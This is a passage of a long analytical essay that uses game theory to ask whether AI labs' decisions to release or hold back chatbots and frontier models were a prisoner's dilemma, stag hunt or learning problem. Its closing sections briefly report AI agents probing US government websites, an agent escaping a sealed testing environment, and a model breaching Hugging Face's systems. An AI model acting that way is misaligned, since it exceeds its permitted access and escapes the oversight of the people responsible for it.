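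At the time, Google plausibly preferred everyone holding back (R) to everyone releasing (P). If people got used to asking chatbots questions, that would threaten its search advertising, and the best it could hope for from a race was to keep what it already had. Its refusals to release LaMDA suggest that it also preferred R to releasing alone (T). So the third condition (R > P) plausibly holds for Google, and the first (T > R) appears to fail.

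OpenAI plausibly preferred everyone releasing to everyone holding back. It had no search engine to protect, and if all the laboratories had kept their chatbots private, it would have remained a supplier of models to software developers. Instead it got the best-known product in the industry. Its doctrine of iterative deployment also suggests this preference, because a company that believes gradual release makes AI safer has no reason to want every laboratory to hold back. Altman did fear a regulatory backlash after the launch, and by December 2025 competition from Google had led him to declare a "code red". These are reasons to think OpenAI would have been better off releasing alone, but they don't show that it would have been better off if nobody had released.

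For Anthropic, the answer depends on what is counted. If only money counts, T was above R, since Perrigo reports that Amodei knew a release could earn Anthropic fame and fortune. P was also above R, because Anthropic's later wealth depended on the boom that ChatGPT started, so Anthropic was in a deadlock. But R was above both P and T if we count everything Amodei says he cared about. He wanted to avoid a race, and he turned down the chance to go first in the summer of 2022.

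Amodei's comparison combines the temptation to release from the first way of counting with the regret from the second. A single set of payoffs could produce both if Anthropic's cost were between 4 and 8. Anthropic would then have released Claude in 2022 and later regretted it.

The answer also depends on how long everyone would have held back. Amodei told an interviewer in 2026 that AI is good to build and that the industry might need to slow down occasionally, "probably temporarily". He would very likely have preferred several more months without public chatbots, but it is much less clear that he would have preferred ten years without them.

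### What this does to the label

If OpenAI was in a deadlock while Google and Anthropic were in something like a stag hunt, no single name fits the episode, but the events still make sense. If OpenAI has a cost of 2 and Anthropic a cost of 10, OpenAI does better to release whatever Anthropic does, getting 6 instead of 0 if Anthropic holds back and 2 instead of −2 if Anthropic releases. Anthropic would rather hold back if OpenAI does, but it can see that OpenAI won't, so it releases and gets −6 instead of −10. Both companies end up with public chatbots, although releasing is dominant only for OpenAI.

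Both companies release, as they would in a prisoner's dilemma, but OpenAI gets 2 instead of the 0 it would get if both had held back. In a prisoner's dilemma, both companies would sign an enforceable agreement to wait, but here OpenAI would refuse unless someone compensated or compelled it.

People who use the label may mean that the public is worse off, not the companies. That is a reasonable worry, but the public isn't a player in this game. If all the companies gain from releasing and everyone else bears the risk, they are more like factories that profit from polluting a river while people downstream drink the water. Amodei made the same comparison in the 2026 interview, when he said that capitalism is a force for good but has to deal with problems like pollution. Voluntary pledges among the factories do little in such a case, since the people harmed most have no part in making them.

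### Could the companies have been wrong about their own payoffs?

Defenders of the dominance claim can reply that Google and Anthropic underestimated the value of releasing. On this view, releasing while rivals held back (T) was always worth more than mutual restraint (R), and the companies' restraint shows only that they believed otherwise.

Google's managers may have misjudged the effects of releasing a chatbot, since even OpenAI's staff greatly underestimated how many people would use ChatGPT. The managers feared that a chatbot that made things up would damage Google's reputation, but the public flocked to ChatGPT even though it made things up. They also worried that a chatbot would hurt search, but search revenue was still growing in 2026.

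For Anthropic the reply is much weaker. According to Singh, the employees who wanted to wait in 2022 worried that if Claude succeeded, other labs would rush out their own chatbots, and they wondered how much testing anyone would do on the second or third. A bigger success than they imagined would have brought more money but also a faster race. If the gain from going alone was 16 instead of 8, and the harm from the race 20 instead of 10, holding back was still the better choice. Releasing would have been better only if Anthropic had underestimated the money by more than it underestimated the harm, and nobody has shown that it did.

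Evidence that Google exaggerated the danger chatbots posed to its business is also evidence that c was low, which weakens the claim that Google would have been better off if nobody had released one. If c was between 4 and 8, Google was in a prisoner's dilemma without knowing it. If c was below 4, Google was better off when everyone released, and there was no dilemma. Google's growing search revenue and the popularity of its Gemini app make the lower range at least as likely as the higher one.

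If the reply is right, the prisoner's dilemma also fails at its main purpose, which is to explain the players' choices. The game predicts what players do from the payoffs they believe they face. Google's managers couldn't have acted on a payoff they didn't know about, and for more than two years they didn't. News of ChatGPT's success changed their minds, so the explanation has to be about what they learned.

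The claim also becomes hard to test. If every release shows that releasing was dominant, and every refusal shows that a company misjudged its payoffs, then no conduct could count against it. Testing it would require measuring T and R independently of what the companies chose. T might be estimated from OpenAI's results, although OpenAI was alone in the market for only a couple of months. R can't be estimated, because no one can observe how the companies would have done if all three had kept holding back after 30 November 2022.

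## What other explanations fit the same events?

Companies can all release their products without being in a prisoner's dilemma. Companies that wanted to wait may have stopped trusting each other to wait. They may have had an unspoken understanding that broke down. Or each may have held back for its own reasons until ChatGPT showed how many people wanted a chatbot. Any of these could have put the same products on the market by March 2023, but what would have prevented the releases depends on which explanation is right.

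### A stag hunt in which trust failed

In a stag hunt, a company prefers to hold back only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. Let p be its estimate of the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth pR + (1 − p)S on average, and releasing is worth pT + (1 − p)P. Holding back is better when

p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S).

The left side is what the company gains by waiting if the rival waits, and the right side is what it loses by waiting if the rival doesn't, each multiplied by its probability. The two sides are equal at the threshold

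p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

With the earlier stag hunt numbers, R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, the threshold is 2/(1 + 2) = 2/3, as before.

A false rumour can make a company too unsure of its rival's restraint to keep waiting. Suppose OpenAI was 80% sure that Anthropic would hold back, which is odds of 4 to 1, and then heard a rumour that Anthropic had a strong chatbot. If that rumour is three times as likely to circulate when a launch is near as when it isn't, the odds fall to 4 to 3, or 57%. OpenAI would then release, even though Anthropic had no plan to launch and both companies would have preferred to wait.

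The less the company prefers waiting to going first, the weaker the rumour can be. If T were 3.9 instead of 3, the threshold would be 95%, and almost any rumour would be enough.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) used the same inequality to ask when competing AI companies would cooperate. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. By cooperation they meant spending enough on safety, including being willing to delay a release, so a company could cooperate and still launch a chatbot. They named five factors that make cooperation more likely. The first raises p, and each of the others changes one payoff. In the stag hunt above, changing any one payoff this way by one point lowers the threshold from two thirds to one half.

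| Factor | Change | Threshold | OpenAI's position in autumn 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises | Still 2/3, but easier to reach | Had heard about Anthropic's chatbot, but apparently not that Anthropic wanted to wait |
| Shared upside | R rises from 4 to 5 | 1/2 | Left no sign of valuing a general delay |
| Low exposure | S rises from 0 to 1 | 1/2 | Feared that a rival would upstage GPT-4 |
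| Low advantage | T falls from 3 to 2 | 1/2 | Expected few users from going first |
| Shared downside | P falls from 2 to 1 | 1/2 | Is not on record as expecting a race |

The low advantage of launching first was the only condition that favoured restraint, and the same low expectations made a launch look harmless. Askell and colleagues add that a company can earn trust by being open about its intentions, but Anthropic had said nothing in public about Claude. It could have told OpenAI privately that it didn't want to go first, but nobody has reported that it did, and OpenAI might not have believed a company founded by its former employees.

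The stag hunt describes Anthropic's conditional restraint well and Google's refusals less well. It explains the rumour's effect on OpenAI only if OpenAI would have kept waiting had it trusted Anthropic. OpenAI's plan for March 2023 suggests it would not have.

### Why the stag hunt fits more powerful AI better

Many recent arguments that AI competition is a stag hunt concern systems that could cause a catastrophe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) credits Katzke and Futerman, and separately Young, with the argument that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, derives the condition under which the race is a stag hunt. Suppose winning is worth W, a disaster is a loss of D, and whoever builds the system has a probability d of causing a disaster. If nobody builds it, everyone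 gets zero. Building it alone is worth (1 − d)W − dD, which is negative when d exceeds W/(W + D). If the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a risk above 10% turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

Nobody in 2022 is on record as thinking that releasing a chatbot carried a risk anywhere near that high. If the risk was one in a thousand, the disaster would have to be 999 times as bad as winning was good. Anthropic's founders may have thought in those terms, since they feared that a race would lead to much more dangerous systems, but a company thinking mainly about customers would not have.

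*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a model of two firms whose research can trigger a disaster that ends profits for both. A firm continues regardless of what its rival does when the risk is low compared with the profit from further progress, but when the risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops.

They then suppose that the rival may be a type that never stops. For two firms to stop together, the odds that the rival is the sensible type must exceed a ratio much like the one behind p*, which is what a firm loses by stopping alone divided by what it loses by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. With one set of their illustrative values, a 9% chance of a sensible rival is enough. Little trust is needed because a disaster would destroy everything. The danger from chatbots in 2022 was much smaller, so companies needed much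 more trust to hold back.

### Does it help to know more about a rival?

If distrust caused the launch, better information about competitors might not have helped. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found that it can make things worse. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Chance sets each team's capability, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability of a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety, so a team can improve its chance of winning by reducing safety, which makes a disaster more likely if it wins.

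The effect of information shows up in a case with two teams, each of which thinks that the other's victory would be as bad as a disaster. Let capability range from 0 to 1.5. The paper's formulas then give these risks:

| What the teams know | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 25% |
| Only their own capability | 50% |
| Everyone's capability | 52% |

When every team's capability is public, the leading team in this example chooses a level of safety equal to its lead, up to full safety. It is careful when it is far ahead and less so when the other team is close. OpenAI's hurried launch after the rumour about Claude looks like the same mechanism on a much smaller scale. In the model, though, the race has a single finish line and no team can decide to wait.

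*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gets the opposite result. In its model, firms continually choose how fast to develop, and the risk of disaster appears when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal progress until they deploy it, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. The paper suggests that placing outside evaluators in the companies could shorten the delay before rivals notice.

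The two models differ mainly in what a company can do with the information. Teams in the earlier model choose their safety level once, so news that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut corners. Firms in the later model can also respond to restraint with restraint. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found both effects even in a race between states over a dangerous technology. States that learn they are far apart compete less, and states that learn they are close drastically reduce safety.

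Altman had apparently heard about Anthropic's capability but not its intentions, so the news could only give him a reason to move faster. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy about capabilities can make it harder to build trust.

### A repeated prisoner's dilemma with retaliation

In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, nothing makes it worthwhile to hold back. If the game continues, each company can threaten to release for good as soon as another does. Suppose that a company gives next month's payoff a weight of δ compared with this month's, where δ is between 0 and 1, and gives the month after that a weight of δ², and so on. Holding back for good is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Releasing now earns T this month and P in every later month, which adds up to T + δP/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good when

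δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the weight on the future must be at least 2/4, or one half.

This assumes that rivals retaliate after one month, but Anthropic took 15 weeks to offer Claude to customers and Google took 16 to open Bard to sign-ups. If the first company to release earns T for four months, the condition becomes δ⁴ ≥ 1/2, so δ must be at least 0.84. Most companies care about next month nearly as much as this one, which would probably be enough to meet the condition if δ didn't also include the chance that the arrangement still exists next month. If there is a one-in-five chance each month that an outsider releases a successful product and ends the arrangement, δ can't be above 0.8, and each company does better to release at once.

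In Fudenberg and Koh's model of development speed, companies can see and answer each other's moves immediately. Under certain limits on the risk, the threat to race forever after any breach can sustain permanent restraint if and only if each company would rather have everyone keep to a safe pace than have everyone race. The formula for δ gives the same result if companies respond fast enough. Any company that prefers R to P will then hold back if it is patient enough.

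The threat of everyone releasing can't deter a company that prefers that outcome to everyone holding back. OpenAI may have been such a company. In the earlier deadlock example, T was 6, R was 0 and P was 2, so δ would have to be at least 1.5 for the threat to work, but δ can't exceed 1.

A repeated race can be a dilemma even when a single round isn't, if racing builds up risk over time. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which each player chooses safe or unsafe development in every round. The payoffs in a single round are T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6, which is a deadlock. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe expect 59 each. Two who are always unsafe expect 68 each, multiplied by the probability of avoiding disaster. If the risk of disaster is above about 13%, both would do better if both were always safe.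 OpenAI might likewise have preferred mutual restraint to a chatbot race if it had expected the race to become that dangerous.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the usual prisoner's dilemma matrix, in which racing is the dominant strategy, partly for the related reason that racing makes opponents more likely to race. ChatGPT fits this objection, since OpenAI could not release it and leave its rivals' choices unchanged. The launch changed those choices within months.

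### Did the companies have an understanding to enforce?

Retaliation can hold companies back only if they know that their rivals' restraint depends on their own. There is no evidence that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed not to release chatbots. An unspoken understanding is possible in principle, but each company would have had to know what the others were holding back in order to reciprocate. Before mid-November 2022, Altman had apparently not heard that Anthropic had an unreleased chatbot.

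Google does not seem to have treated OpenAI as party to any understanding either. In *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023), an interview on the New York Times podcast Hard Fork, the host Kevin Roose reminded Pichai that two months before ChatGPT he had listed Google's competitors without mentioning OpenAI. Pichai replied that Google had followed GPT-2 and GPT-3 and knew how good OpenAI's people were. Chief executives tend to name large companies when asked about competitors, so the omission proves little about Google's private view. But it is some evidence against the idea that Google was holding LaMDA back so that OpenAI would hold back too.

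The companies would also have had to agree on what counted as a breach. Askell and colleagues warn that vague agreements may leave no clear line between keeping and breaking them. OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3, Google had its AI Test Kitchen, and Meta had put BlenderBot on the public internet. None of these releases set off retaliation.

Google and Anthropic released chatbots after ChatGPT, as they would if they were carrying out the threat. But both had reasons to do so even without the threat once a rival was competing for users. If a punishment also benefits the company that inflicts it, an outsider can't easily tell it from ordinary competition.

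Even with an understanding, the companies would have needed trust. As Askell and colleagues note, repetition can give a prisoner's dilemma the payoffs of a stag hunt. Suppose T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, with a weight of 0.6 on the future. A company that releases against a rival practising conditional restraint gets 5 at first and 1 afterwards, a weighted average of 2.6. If both practise conditional restraint, each gets 3. If both release from the start, each gets 1, and a company that holds back for one month against a releasing rival averages 0.6. These averages follow the stag hunt order, R > T > P > S, and p* is one half, so each company has to think it at least as likely as not that its rival will return its restraint. A false rumour that lowers this estimate below one half can therefore end restraint in a repeated game too.

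### Learning that people wanted chatbots

The simplest alternative needs no game at all. Suppose that a company gains v if the public takes to its chatbot and loses c if the release goes badly. Let q now stand for the probability that the public takes to it. Releasing is worth qv − (1 − q)c, which is positive when

q > c / (v + c).

With v = 10 and c = 5, the company should release when q is above one third. If it thinks q is 20%, it expects to lose 2 by releasing, so it keeps the chatbot private. If ChatGPT's success raises its estimate to 80%, it expects to gain 7 and releases. The company changes its decision because it has learned something about users, while its payoffs and its trust in others stay the same.

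Pichai described Google's surprise in much this way on Hard Fork. He said he was surprised by "the reception from users", not by OpenAI's ability. He thought Google had perhaps looked a bit more at where such models go wrong, while users were seeing their potential. ChatGPT may also have lowered c by showing that people would forgive a chatbot's mistakes. If c fell from 5 to 2, the threshold would fall from one third to one sixth.

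This explanation also fits OpenAI's decision to shelve a chatbot that its early testers weren't enthusiastic about, and Google's lack of response to BlenderBot and Character.AI. BlenderBot flopped, which was a reason to lower q.

The evidence from BlenderBot is weaker than it looks. A rival's unpopular chatbot takes no users away, so a company worried only about competition would ignore it too. Google may therefore have cared about ChatGPT's success because of what it revealed about demand or because it threatened Google's search engine. The urgency of Google's response suggests that the threat mattered, since a company that had only discovered a new market could have entered it more slowly.

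A company may also wait to learn about demand even when q is already high enough to justify a release. Askell and colleagues point out that late entrants can benefit from their predecessors' research and know more about the market. Suppose that q is 0.4, so releasing now is worth 4 − 3 = 1. If the company expects a rival to test the market soon, and a successful second entrant would still gain 6, waiting is worth more, at 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. If several companies reason this way, they could all hold back for a long time, each hoping that another will take the risk.

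In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published on 22 December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT came out, AI Impacts researcher Katja Grace offers a reason to take this kind of restraint seriously. She argued that people wrongly picture coordination as cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, with everyone always tempted to defect. She wrote that the whole world coordinates on hardly ever eating sand because almost nobody wants to, and that most people avoid Victorian clothes, even if they find them beautiful, because wearing them would be odd.

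Before ChatGPT, Google expected a public chatbot to embarrass it, and OpenAI expected people to show little interest in one. The failures of Tay and Galactica had also made releasing a chatbot seem likely to bring ridicule. The companies could all hold back without any agreement because each had its own reason. Their restraint could therefore end as soon as those reasons disappeared, and ChatGPT removed Google's and OpenAI's within days.

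Grace also listed valuable technologies that she thought people had held back out of concern for safety or ethics. By her account, US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. She concluded that economic forces are weaker than people commonly assume. Google's two years of refusals modestly support her view. But in most of her examples, regulators or strong taboos held the technology back, and no regulator was stopping anyone from releasing a chatbot.

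Grace's arguments about racing apply less well to 2022. In TIME in 2023, she argued that AI differs from an arms race because the winner may be advanced AI itself, so rushing can be the losing move. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she still holds that going fast is not clearly good even from a selfish point of view. These are reasons to doubt the value of winning a race to very powerful systems, but the race in 2022 was to release a chatbot, and OpenAI profited greatly from winning it.

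Demand doesn't explain Anthropic's choice well. Amodei feared that releasing Claude would start a race, which could happen only if Claude attracted a lot of attention. Expecting more demand would have made him more worried. OpenAI had also learned little new about demand for chatbots when it reversed its decision.

### Evidence that would separate the accounts

The accounts differ most over what a company believed about its rivals and what it would have done if it had had good reason to rely on a promise that they would all hold back.

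| Account | What mattered before the release | Effect of a credible promise |
|---|---|---|
| One-off prisoner's dilemma | Releasing pays whatever rivals do | The company releases and gets T |
| Stag hunt | How likely rivals are to hold back | The company holds back |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Whether rivals would retaliate | The company holds back only if it still expects retaliation |
| Learning about demand | How the public would receive a chatbot | None, and it releases once it expects enough demand |

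Nobody made OpenAI such a promise in 2022, but the company had made one of its own in a 2018 charter that Askell and colleagues quote. If a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. Anthropic's chatbot was not AGI, so the pledge didn't apply. Still, when a safety-conscious rival had a strong model, OpenAI tried to release a chatbot first.

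Later statements by executives suggest that they were by then considering what rivals would do, which the demand account leaves out. In March 2023 more than 1,000 people signed a letter asking laboratories to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. When Hard Fork asked Pichai whether Google would do it, he said "but if others aren't doing that", and added that it would take governments to make a pause effective. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* reports that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Amodei agreed that he would prefer that, but called an enforceable agreement very hard to get.

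These answers sound like a stag hunt, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma could honestly give them too, since it also prefers everyone holding back to everyone releasing. Such a company would still break the agreement if it could get away with it, and Amodei's concern about enforcement suggests he thinks some rivals would. All three men were also discussing much stronger systems than the chatbots of 2022, and their companies were already in the race.

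Private records would be better evidence. If OpenAI's messages from mid-November 2022 show that Altman would have kept to the March plan had he known that Anthropic meant to wait, they would confirm that the rumour set the date, but not that OpenAI wanted a world without public chatbots. Showing that would take a record of OpenAI discussing what it would do in March if Google and Anthropic were still holding back. At Google, the useful documents would be the reviews in which it decided not to release Meena and LaMDA. If they mention only offensive answers and unreliable facts, Google was not playing any of these games in 2020 and 2021. If they also give the lack of rival launches as a reason not to hurry, Google's restraint was more conditional than its executives have admitted.

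## Have other decisions to hold back a model ended the same way?

Google and Anthropic each began releasing a chatbot within four months of ChatGPT's launch. Companies have held out for longer in other cases. In 2019 OpenAI kept to a nine-month plan for releasing its text generator GPT-2, although other groups had caught up with it. Google kept its image generator, Imagen, out of Bard for about seventeen months after a competitor released one for free. Anthropic has restricted its Mythos models since April 2026, but it also sells the public a version with stronger safeguards.

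### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only the smallest version, fearing that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or fill social media with abuse. The smallest version had 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the staged release as an attempt to buy time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

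Outsiders soon tried to build the full model. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had reproduced it and would publish the result. He changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. He argued that if someone undercut every company that tried to be careful, companies would stop trying. His version also turned out to be much weaker than OpenAI's. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, published a model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They reasoned that others could easily do the same, and that a public model would help people learn to detect machine-written text.

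OpenAI did not speed up in response. That August it had said it expected to release the full model in a few months, though a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version might change the plan. In November OpenAI acknowledged that others had since released larger models, but said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) called the original decision to withhold the code and training data unusual.

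In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI said that it had found minimal evidence of misuse and had learned more about GPT-2's benefits. The staged release may have worked, or the danger may have been small from the start. Either way, waiting did OpenAI little harm, because it did not yet sell language models and so had no customers to lose to Gokaslan and Cohen.

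### Image generators, 2022

In April 2022 OpenAI presented DALL-E 2, which turns written descriptions into pictures, and a month later Google presented Imagen, which does the same. OpenAI gradually gave access to people on a waitlist. Google's researchers published a paper but no code or public demo, because they worried about misuse and about the biased and offensive material in the web images they had trained on.

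Stability AI also planned to release Stable Diffusion in stages, first letting people use the model on its own servers and later publishing the weights, the file of trained parameters. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), someone leaked the weights twelve days after the hosted version opened. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own computer and remove its safeguards, and the company cannot take the weights back. Stability AI officially published the weights in August 2022.

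OpenAI dropped the DALL-E 2 waitlist on 28 September, about five weeks after Stable Diffusion's release. The competition probably hastened the move, but OpenAI was already widening access and had started inviting a million people from the waitlist in July.

Google waited much longer. It let testers and some business customers use Imagen in 2023, and added it to Bard in February 2024. Google had refused to release LaMDA for similar reasons, yet it opened a chatbot to sign-ups sixteen weeks after ChatGPT. The most likely explanation is that a chatbot could take searches away from Google, while an image generator mostly could not. In the terms of the game, releasing after a rival (P) was worth much more than staying out (S) for chatbots, but little or no more for image generators. Google may also have waited because it thought fake photographs were more dangerous than false sentences.

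### Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but did not put it on general sale. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic restricted access to a consortium of technology companies, which it called Project Glasswing. Anthropic did this because the model was very good at finding and exploiting software security flaws, and the company wanted maintainers of important software to find those flaws before attackers could.

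The consortium included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations also got access, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) says Amazon's cloud customers could use the model only if they were on an approved list, which gave priority to companies critical to the internet and maintainers of open-source software.

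Holding back Mythos Preview probably cost Anthropic sales, because the model was better than its predecessor at much more than hacking. WaveSpeedAI, a software vendor that quotes Anthropic's documentation, reports that Mythos Preview scored 97.6% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 42.3% for the previous model. Anthropic said it did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally but eventually wanted customers to be able to use models of its class safely.

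Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude Mythos has partly ended the same way. The log in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that the company extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, then offered Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 only to vetted groups. But *How to Use Claude Mythos*, on the personal website mythos.one, reports that Claude Fable 5.1, on general sale since 1 September 2026, is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with different safeguards. Fable declines high-risk requests about cybersecurity and the life sciences, or passes them to another Claude model.

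OpenAI was the first competitor known to have a comparable model. In July, it came to light that an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated a different model, Astra, as its first at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rating came about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, though OpenAI may have reached that level sooner in the laboratory.

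OpenAI added stronger safeguards to Astra and sold it to subscribers instead of limiting it to a consortium. Subscribers used it so much that OpenAI had stopped accepting new sign-ups for its $200 plan by 11 September, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Fable 5.1 went on sale the same day OpenAI announced Astra's rating, so Anthropic can hardly have been reacting to it.

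The US government also restricted access, which it had not done with earlier models. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reported in October 2026 that the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and that Anthropic restored them on 1 July. It also reported that OpenAI had at first limited the release of an earlier model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. When the government makes a company wait, the company loses less to its rivals if they have to wait too. But the June order applied only to Anthropic, so at first it did not restrict Anthropic's rivals.

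### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an independent analysis, explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. This commitment did not depend on what competitors did.

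Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause on 24 February 2026. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem", since the total risk from AI depends on several developers. The company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by PC Gamer.

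This is the argument that holding back alone is worse than joining in (P above S), but Anthropic made it as a prediction, writing that the situation "has not yet arisen". It also reported that it had been able to introduce the protections it adopted in May 2025 alone and at reasonable cost. So the change shows what Anthropic expected to lose from holding back, not that it had already lost anything.

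Competition was also only part of the explanation. Anthropic (2026) said it had struggled to tell whether its models had crossed the danger thresholds. The models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high either. Governments had moved slowly, and no company acting alone could meet the strictest security standard, which was meant to stop the most capable state hackers. Anthropic would have faced all three problems even without competitors.

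The new policy contains three commitments that depend on competitors. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
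| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their protections, and delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic's promise to wait while it leads resembles its condition for releasing the first Claude. Its promise to match careful competitors is a written commitment to conditional restraint. But the policy contains no promise for when competitors are close behind and careless, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for changing the policy. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

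The condition on every competitor is also hard to meet. Suppose four rivals have such models, and Anthropic thinks each is 80% likely to be careful, independently of the others. The chance that all four are careful is 0.8⁴, or 41%. To be two-thirds sure of all four, the threshold in the earlier stag hunt example, Anthropic would need to be about 90% sure of each. A group of companies can therefore fail to hold back even if each trusts every other fairly well.

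OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities allow it to lower its standards in response to a competitor's release. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". These conditions limit the clause considerably. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the clause may have changed since.

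Amodei's "race to the top" had some success. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that governments in California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require them. Companies copied Anthropic in publishing safety rules, which required them to give up fairly little. Nobody has shown that a promise to pause would spread the same way, and Anthropic has now withdrawn its own promise.

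### The 2026 calls for a slowdown

In June 2026 Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing development of the most advanced AI, because its models were increasingly able to design their own successors (Semafor). It did not propose to pause alone, arguing that this would only change which laboratory was in the lead (Quartz, 2026). A credible slowdown would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped.

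The next month, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to help build the tools to slow development if necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. Some signatories wanted more. In comments quoted by Axios, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", and his colleague Alex Zhao warned that governments afraid of falling behind might tolerate catastrophic risks.

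In September Altman told OpenAI's staff that he was considering a voluntary pause together with rival laboratories. Two weeks later OpenAI alone paused the training of its latest models, for the second time in three months. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI did so hours after disclosing that its agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, links the September pause to an agent that escaped from a sealed testing environment, and quotes OpenAI as saying the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

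If OpenAI is right about the cost, the pause is a counterexample to the claim that a company always does better by pressing on. But OpenAI has an interest in making the cost sound large, and lawmakers were pressuring it at the time. The pause also applied to training and testing its most capable models, not to selling existing products such as Astra.

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman used OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* to call for shared limits. Constantin reports that they want laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to prove they have enough safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious laboratories do not fall behind. But Altman and Brockman did not propose a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules.

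Without penalties, such an agreement could hold in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma. Either the two men think laboratories mainly lack assurance that the others will also hold back, or they left the hardest part, the penalties, for later. Their proposal is also weak evidence of what OpenAI would do, because a company can safely call for a slowdown it doesn't expect to happen.

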